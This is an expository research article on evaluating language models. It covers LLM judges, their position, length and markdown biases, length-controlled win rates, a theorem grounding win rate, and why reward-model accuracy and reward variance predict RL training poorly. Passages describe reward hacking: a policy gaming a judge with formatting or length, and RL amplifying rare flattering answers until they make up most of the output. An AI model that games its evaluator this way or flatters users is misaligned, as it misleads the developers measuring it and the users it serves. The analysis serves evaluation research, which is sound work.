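Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that always writes the highest-reward answer has the highest win rate against every reference. The example shows that this result does not extend to imperfect policies, which are usually the ones developers choose between.

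In practice, rankings also depend on the reference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, once with each model as the reference. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, any two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, investigated which references work best. They had judges compare all 22 models with one another on 750 prompts, then checked how closely a ranking based on a single reference matched the full ranking. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the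 strongest model in the set, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, the ranking based on Gemma ordered about 5 differently from the full ranking, and the one based on o3 about 21.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst references because they beat or lost to the other models too consistently. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't be used to rank the others. Changing the reference had about as large an effect as changing the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling model as the reference for leaderboards. With three or fewer models, or where a natural baseline exists, they recommend avoiding an arbitrary reference. A developer deciding between two checkpoints can compare them directly.

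### Cycles in judgments

A ranking may also depend on the reference because the judge's preferences are non-transitive. For example, a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ordering of the three fits those preferences. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are such cycles, so a judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

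Xu, Ruis and colleagues found cycles for 4% to 8% of instructions when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, most often among models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%, close to what random choices would give. Three studies from 2026 tested other judges. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries from eight systems. *LFQA-HP-1M* covers long answers to questions, and Zarei, Chang and colleagues, in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian.

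| Study | Judge | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 4–8% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21–23% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Four models | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | 0–1.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Zarei and colleagues count only triples in which the judge chose the same winner in both presentation orders for all three pairs. In the worst cases, this left between 117 and 161 of 800 triples. Their low rate means that judges are coherent when their choices don't depend on presentation order, which may not be often.

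Gupta and Kumar warn that low average cycle rates hide unreliable cases, because 33% to 50% of their documents, depending on the judge, had at least one cycle for coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency. These percentages are high partly because the eight summaries of each document form 56 triples. A cycle rate of 0.8% spread evenly would put at least one cycle in about 36% of documents, and the judge with that rate had at least one in 33%. The warning does apply to Mistral Small, whose cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. If its 4.1% rate were spread evenly, about 90% of documents would have a cycle, but only half did, and in the worst document 30% of triples were cyclic.

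A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model. The model's repeated choices can mix several consistent orderings and look incoherent when pooled.

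Averaging over many prompts removes most cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found none among their 20 models after averaging over all instructions and both presentation orders, but the win rates still didn't fit Bradley-Terry exactly. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so under Bradley-Terry GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72%, which is a gap of 164 Elo points instead of 131. A perfectly consistent judge can produce the same kind of mismatch, as with policies A and B above, so this doesn't show that the judge was inconsistent.

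Xu, Ruis and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is small, and 20 models need 190 pairings instead of the 19 needed with a single reference. Another version needs fewer pairings because it compares each new model only with models of similar strength, so the number of pairings per model grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

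### Human and model judges

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) calls human win rate the gold standard, but notes that it is costly and that the size and nature of the worker pool can bias it. Most evaluators therefore use a language model as the judge and check how often it agrees with people.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, an early chatbot benchmark. In the best set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer against a rubric, reasoned step by step and saw every pair in both orders. It matched the human label 71% of the time. The labels included "tie", which the judge had to match exactly, so this figure is not comparable with accuracies that leave ties out.

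Imperfect agreement is not always a serious problem for a win rate. If a judge reverses the human verdict at random with probability $e$, it reports

$$W_{\text{judge}} = e+(1-2e)\,W_{\text{human}}$$

If a judge picks the wrong winner at random in 20% of comparisons, two policies with true win rates of 70% and 60% would have measured win rates of 62% and 56%. The order stays the same, but the evaluator needs more comparisons to detect the smaller gap. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can favour one policy's habits and so reverse the order. Two judges that agree with people equally often can differ in how systematic their errors are. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of the four judges it examined had a bias related to length, and warns that agreement with people can obscure such differences.

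#### Position

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues showed four judges pairs of summaries of similar length in both orders and made them choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by picking the same position both times on 24% of pairs in its better layout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on up to 53%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges more often favoured the summary next to the article, whether it came first or last.

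Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is compatible with Zarei and colleagues' result because the tests differed. Soumik used identical answers and let the judge call a tie, whereas Zarei and colleagues used different but closely matched summaries and forced a choice. A judge with no clear preference may choose by position when it can't call a tie.

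The standard correction for position bias is to present each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge always picks the first answer, each policy then gets 50%, which removes the advantage of position but doesn't show which policy is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer preference cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than assigning positions at random. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, where position affected over 96% of instructions, averaging slightly increased the number of cycles.

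It is less clear whether judges should be able to declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by giving the judge an "equal" option and having it reflect on each criterion. Xu, Ruis and colleagues, who used older judges and different prompts, found that allowing ties made both position bias and cycles worse, so evaluators should probably test the option on the judge they plan to use.

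#### Length and style

Soumik also wrote pairs of answers with the same content, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

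| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Some preference for markdown may be legitimate, because it can make an answer easier to read. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human sample is too small for a precise estimate, but 97% is far above 57%. A policy could raise its win rate with such a judge just by adding bullet points.

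Length bias varies between judges. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested fifteen judges on answers to factual questions, some terse and some padded with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Cheap models such as Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured the padded answers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 barely did, although the result for Claude Opus 4.8 rests on a single set of 30 answers. GPT-4o-mini chose the padded answer in every pair of equal quality but penalized obvious filler, which suggests that biased judges favour the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

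### Correcting for length

One way to remove the effect of length is to equalize it before judging. Zarei and colleagues counted the words in each summary and asked the model to rewrite it until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. Among pairs on which judges chose a winner, the longer summary won 74% before the rewriting and 57% after, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. However, this method measures how well a policy writes to a word limit rather than how well it writes normally.

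Dubois and colleagues leave the answers alone and correct the win rate statistically. Their question is what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

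Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of model $m$ and reference $b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths. The tanh function levels off, so additional length matters less as the difference grows. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for another. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. If, for some instruction, the model term is −0.4, the length term is +1.0 and the instruction term is zero, the raw preference is 65% and the length-controlled preference is 40%.

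The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase was only marginally significant ($p=0.07$).

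A developer could exploit the length correction by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, because the regression would then attribute the losses to length and adjust the score back up. Dubois and colleagues prevent this with a mild penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length.

Length control assumes that the extra length is not itself a sign of quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't always test this. Suppose each answer $i$ has its own quality $\theta_i$ and a length $x_i$, and the judge adds a bonus $c$ for each unit of length. The judge's choices then depend only on differences in $\theta_i + c\,x_i$. For any number $\delta$, the substitution

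$$\theta_i \to \theta_i+\delta x_i, \qquad c \to c-\delta$$

leaves every preference probability unchanged. If an answer one unit longer wins 73% of the time, it may be better by one unit of reward, or it may be equally good and benefit from the judge's bias. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave Xu, Zeng and colleagues no further information about which was true.

AlpacaEval's regression avoids this problem because it estimates one overall strength for each model instead of a separate quality for each answer. It can therefore estimate the length effect from how a model's results vary with the length of its answers. That estimate measures bias only if a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, apart from what the instruction term captures. Otherwise, a model that writes longer answers when more detail is useful would lose credit for that detail.

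The same correction can therefore help or hurt. On part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which many of the worse answers are superficially attractive, correcting for length and format raised a judge's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used the labels to help fit that correction. On SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, the method recovered 52% of the best summaries without a correction and 43% with one that used no labels.

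The evaluator can find out which case applies in two ways. One is to have the same content written at two lengths, so that any preference between the versions must come from the length. The other is to check whether the correction improves agreement with a small set of trusted labels. With at least ten labels, this check never selected a harmful correction in 6,000 trials at each number of labels. But it missed many helpful ones, and even with 40 labels it selected a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

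### Why win rate: the argument from preference data

Despite these difficulties, Zhang and Ranganath argue that no evaluation other than win rate is adequate if preference data is the only evidence. They consider any evaluation $\phi$ that takes a generator, a distribution of prompts, a population's preferences and a reference, and returns a number. They call $\phi$ grounded if it meets two conditions.

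The first is preference-consistency. Suppose there is only one prompt $x$, the policy always writes $y$ and the reference always writes $y'$. The score must then be

$$\phi = h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

for some strictly increasing function $h$. Without this condition, a policy could earn a high score by writing only an answer that people reject.

The second condition, prevalence-consistency, concerns mixtures. If a policy behaves like $\pi_1$ a fraction $a$ of the time and like $\pi_2$ the rest of the time, its score must be

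$$\phi(a\pi_1+(1-a)\pi_2)=a\,\phi(\pi_1)+(1-a)\,\phi(\pi_2)$$

The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of references. The proof uses this condition three times and preference-consistency once:

1. Any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts, so the overall score is the average of the scores on each prompt, weighted by how often the prompt occurs.
2. On a given prompt, the policy is a mixture of policies that always write one answer. The score on that prompt is therefore the average over the policy's answers, weighted by their probabilities.
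3. The reference is likewise a mixture of single answers, so each of those scores is an average over the reference's answers.
4. What remains is one prompt with one answer from each side, and preference-consistency fixes its score as $h(P(y\succ y'\mid x))$.

Together, the steps give

$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\rho}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Conversely, every average of this form meets both conditions. The proof is short because prevalence-consistency already requires the score to be an average, and preference-consistency then determines what is averaged.

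#### Why accuracy on fixed pairs fails

A policy can also be scored on fixed pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues define its ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy doesn't follow the rule for mixtures. Suppose one policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the rejected answer 2%, while another gives them 1% and 5%. Their accuracies on this pair are 100% and 0%, so under the rule an equal mixture of the two would score 50%. But the mixture gives the answers probabilities of 5.5% and 3.5%, so its accuracy is 100%.

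A policy can have perfect ranking accuracy on a pair of answers and still write terrible answers almost every time. For example, it might give the preferred answer a probability of 0.2%, the rejected one 0.1%, and a terrible third answer 99.7%. Zhang and Ranganath give a similar explanation for why a lower DPO loss on fixed pairs need not mean a higher win rate.

### How far the argument reaches

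The theorem is correct given its conditions, but it leaves several choices open, and some of them can change which policy looks better.

The evaluator must still choose whose preferences to use, because the proof takes the preference probabilities as given. If the judge is a language model, the win rate reflects that model's preferences, including any preference for markdown. With human judges, pooling can hide disagreement between users. If 60% of users always prefer the policy's brief answers and 40% always prefer the reference's detailed ones, the win rate is 60%. It would also be 60% if every user preferred the policy's answer 60% of the time. The win rate alone can't distinguish these cases, even though in the first one 40% of users are worse off with the policy every time.

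The theorem doesn't select a reference either. It holds for each one separately, so both rankings of policies A and B above count as grounded. Nor does it fix the function $h$. Zhang and Ranganath note that under Bradley-Terry, average reward is a transformed win rate in which $h$ is the log-odds function:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y\succ y'\mid x)}{1-P(y\succ y'\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y')]$$

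The reference contributes only a constant to this measure, so it can't affect the ranking. Policy B scores half a unit of reward higher than policy A against every reference, but A's ordinary win rate against the weak reference is ten points higher than B's. Two grounded evaluations can therefore rank the same policies differently, even with the same prompts, preferences and reference. Preference data can't show whether one outstanding answer makes up for one poor one, so an evaluator has to decide.

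The requirement to average is the most debatable part when rare bad answers matter most. If one answer in a thousand contains dangerous medical advice, those answers can lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Slightly better phrasing in other answers could raise it by more than that.

A different $h$ does not help much. The logarithm heavily penalizes very unpopular answers. For example, an answer that people would prefer in only one of a million comparisons scores −13.8. But if one answer in a thousand is that bad and people prefer the others 60% of the time, the bad answers lower the average score by only about 0.013. Raising the rate at which people prefer the other answers from 60% to 61% adds about 0.017, which more than cancels the loss.

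No choice of $h$ can make the win rate reflect how much is at stake, because preference probabilities only measure how often people prefer an answer. Nearly everyone would prefer a sound answer to a dangerous one, or to a harmless one full of typing errors. If the two flawed answers each have a 1% chance of being preferred, every grounded evaluation gives them the same score. Measuring the danger requires information from outside the preference data, such as a count of harmful answers, which developers who care about rare failures should report alongside the win rate.

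The theorem applies only to generators, so accuracy is still a valid test of a reward model as a classifier. The evaluator who chooses the test pairs determines whether they resemble the answers a policy will write during training.

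## Why an accurate reward model can train a weak policy

Under some simple assumptions, a more accurate reward model always produces better answers, and accuracy alone determines how much better. Suppose that the gold scores $g$ and proxy scores $r$ of a policy's answers to a prompt are both normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that they are jointly normal with correlation $c$, which means that the proxy score is a shrunken gold score plus independent noise:

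$$r = c\,g + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\varepsilon$$

Accuracy follows from a geometric argument. Take two random answers. The difference in their gold scores is proportional to a standard normal variable $u$, and the difference in their proxy scores is proportional to $c\,u+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,v$, where $v$ is a second, independent normal variable. The point $(u,v)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold difference changes sign across one line through the origin and the proxy difference across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos c$. The reward model is wrong only when the point falls in one of the two wedges between them, which happens with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. Therefore

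$$\mathrm{Acc} = 1-\frac{\arccos c}{\pi} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and selects the one with the highest proxy score. An answer with proxy score $r$ has an expected gold score of $c\,r$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the selected answer has an expected proxy score of $m_n$ and therefore an expected gold score of $c\,m_n$. With $c=0.7$, accuracy is about 75%. Since $m_{16}$ is about 1.77, best-of-16 then raises the expected gold score by about 1.24 standard deviations.

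The table shows the win rate at different accuracies under these assumptions. Each win rate compares the best-of-16 answer with a single answer from the same policy, using a judge that always prefers the answer with the higher gold score.

| Accuracy | Correlation | Gain from best-of-16 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 78% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 88% |
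| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 93% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 94% |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% adds about 13 percentage points to the win rate, but raising it from 90% to 100% adds less than two. Even with a perfect reward model, the win rate can't exceed about 94%, because the opponent's single answer is the best of the 17 answers one time in 17.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the same case, with the proxy equal to the gold score plus independent normal noise. They find that a policy gains $c^2$ units of gold reward for each unit of proxy reward, so at 75% accuracy only half of the apparent improvement is real. They calculate accuracy by numerically evaluating an integral whose closed form is the arcsine formula. In their experiments, some real reward models fell far from the predicted curve, and models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently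 under heavy optimization.

Real reward models can break the assumptions in several ways. Their errors may be concentrated among the answers they score highest. Training may lead the policy to write answers that the test pairs didn't cover. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, which form 45 pairs. One reward model ranks the worst answer first and the other nine in the correct order. It is wrong on the nine pairs that include the worst answer and right on the other 36, so its accuracy is 80%, but its top-ranked answer is the worst of the ten. Another reward model ranks the best answer first and the other nine in reverse order. It is right only on the nine pairs that include the best answer, so its accuracy is 20%, even though its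 top-ranked answer is the best available.

How much this matters depends on how many answers the developer selects from. The table shows the average true rank of the chosen answer, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), when the reward model scores a random subset of the ten answers.

| Answers in the subset | Perfect model | 80% accurate | 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
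| 4 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With two answers, accuracy measures exactly how often a model chooses the better one, so the more accurate model does better, but with five or more the less accurate model does. The 80% model performs best with two answers and gets worse with each answer added, because each one makes the subset more likely to include the overrated answer.

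A less contrived reward model can fail in the same way. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a confident falsehood that makes them worse than all the others, and the reward model scores these answers highest but ranks everything else perfectly. It misranks only the pairs that contain exactly one such answer, which are about 2% of random pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-16 returns a bad answer 15% of the time, and best-of-256 does so 92% of the time.

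It would therefore make sense to test reward models on the pairs that matter most for selection, but those pairs seem to depend on the algorithm. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor answer for best-of-n sampling, and on pairs of a top and a middling answer for PPO. They suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy comes to write answers near the top of the ranking, and the reward model has to be accurate there.

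### Answers unlike the test pairs

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common. Under the KL-penalized objective, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

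Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers flatters the user, and the reward model scores flattering answers one point higher than all others, which get equal scores. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of a flattering answer is multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling, so flattering answers make up 69% of the optimal policy's output. A test set of 2,000 pairs from the starting policy would probably not contain any. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a slightly larger KL divergence than this optimal policy (5.9 against 5.7) but would return a flattering answer only about 10% of the time.

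Test pairs can be unrepresentative even before training starts, because many come from other models. To measure how much this matters, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and on-policy pairs, which were sampled from the policy to be trained. ArmoRM, a high-quality public reward model, supplied the gold reward and labeled all the pairs. The table shows the two extreme mixtures in an experiment with Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

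| Training pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All from UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 55.3% |
| All on-policy | 54.6% | 66.2% |

A developer who tested both reward models on UltraFeedback would choose the first, which is 20 points more accurate there, although it does little better than chance on the answers it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind, accurate on the fixed dataset but not on the policy's own answers, trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

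Testing a reward model on the starting policy's answers solves only part of the problem, because the policy's answers keep changing during training and the reward model can become less accurate on them, as Stiennon and colleagues' summarization reward models did. Wen and colleagues also found that sampling test answers from the starting policy did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the trained policy's performance. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model is still reliable late in training needs new labels on answers from that stage.

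### Reward variance

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 0.001 affects reinforcement learning but not accuracy or best-of-n sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

The reason is easiest to see with a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training changes the parameters in the direction

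$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to the prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average, and the push is proportional to how far above average it is. If all the likely answers have almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes. An answer with a very high reward doesn't help much if the policy almost never writes it, because its probability also multiplies the push.

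Reward variance captures both conditions in one number:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The last expression is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn from the policy. For a tabular policy, the gradient's length is at most the square root of the reward variance.

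Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores the better answer 1 and the other 0, while a second scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but without a KL penalty, training with the second takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same probabilities. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy under the second reward model writes the better answer only 50.5% of the time, so more training would not help.

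#### The lower bound on training time

Razin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$, with all rewards between −1 and 1. For any KL penalty strength $\beta$ below about 10, which covers all practical values, their bound is

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{1-e^{-\gamma/9}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

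Here $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $J$ is an upper limit on how strongly the policy's parameters can affect its next-token scores. The variance is of the training reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers to each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to an increase in any reward, including the gold reward. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

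Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when reward variance is low. That alone doesn't guarantee slow training, because a small gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The new step in the proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective vanish too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

The bound is too loose to predict how long a run will take, since the factor $8L^2$ is already about two million for answers of up to 512 tokens. It also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. For tabular policies, a tighter bound makes the minimum time inversely proportional to the square root of the variance, as in the example with two answers.

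#### A perfect but slow teacher

A second theorem compares training the same tabular starting policy with two different reward models. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by $\gamma$, while training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly achieves the same increase quickly.

The slow teacher ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores lie within an interval of width $1/T$. Their variance is therefore at most $1/T^2$, so the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The fast teacher gives the maximum score to one good answer and much lower scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. Its accuracy can be as low as $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. With ten answers that is 20%, and the fast teacher is the reward model from the earlier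 example that put the best answer first and reversed the rest.

Training is guaranteed to be quick only if the starting policy is likely enough to write the good answer $y$. The time is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, so if the policy writes $y$ once in a million attempts, this bound is too large to be useful. The KL penalty must also be weak enough.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy, high or low, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because the gold reward of a policy trained with an inaccurate reward model is more likely to start falling.

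The theory simplifies real training in two ways. The comparison of teachers assumes a tabular policy, in which learning about one answer does not affect similar answers to the same prompt or answers to other prompts, although it does in a real language model. The lower bound above covers real network architectures, but $J$ could in principle grow during training and offset a low variance. All the theorems also assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

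#### Why rescaling the rewards is not enough

Multiplying all the rewards by a large number increases their variance but may not improve training. Training estimates its gradient from samples, and if the gaps between rewards are small, noise can dominate the estimate. Multiplying the rewards amplifies this noise along with the gaps. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers, but how best to increase variance remains an open question.

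A single multiplier also can't correct a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Developers usually normalize scores across all prompts together, which leaves this imbalance in place.

### What happened with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, which they first fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models on mixtures containing between 0% and 100% on-policy pairs. They also built a reward that would train the policy slowly. To do this, they multiplied the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged.

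To compare variances fairly, they sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and rescaled each reward model's 5,000 scores to a standard deviation of 1. The average variance within prompts is then roughly the share of total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't learn from because it doesn't choose its prompts.

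| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Slow teacher | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a policy with each reward model in three separate runs of six epochs, using RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The slow teacher raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The theory allows for this because the gold reward has a lower variance than any of the five. The advantage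 was temporary, because the gold reward levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may eventually fall.

The perfectly accurate reward model that trained the policy slowly shows that accuracy isn't sufficient, but it is an artificial case, because nobody would deliberately flatten a good model's rewards on half of its prompts. The five learned models and the repetitions of the experiment in other settings are better evidence about ordinary practice. The table gives the correlation, across about half a dozen reward models, between their properties and the gain in reward after one epoch. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

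| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | On-policy accuracy and gold gain | Variance with accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicted how fast the proxy reward would rise in every setting, as the theory implies. Outside the main experiment, it predicted the gold reward much less well. Combining variance with accuracy worked well in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the learned reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference between them. The exact values deserve little weight because there were so few reward models and the slow teacher lowered the correlations for accuracy.

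This check takes little compute, because a developer can generate a few thousand answers from the starting policy, score them with each candidate reward model and compare the variances of the scores before training anything.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Accuracy on a fixed test set depends only on the reward model, but reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent answer 1 and every other answer −1. For a policy that writes the excellent answer 30% of the time, the variance is 0.84. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is 0.0004, because nearly all of its answers get the same score.

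Razin and colleagues prove this for two reward models, each of which rewards a different excellent answer. Each reward model is better than the other at training policies that already produce its rewarded answer fairly often, but training can be arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never produce it. The two groups of policies start with the same expected gold reward, so initial quality doesn't explain the difference.

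To test this on real models, they used each of four public reward models to train several starting policies for two epochs. The table shows each reward model's score on the first RewardBench and the resulting increase in normalized gold reward.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
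| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
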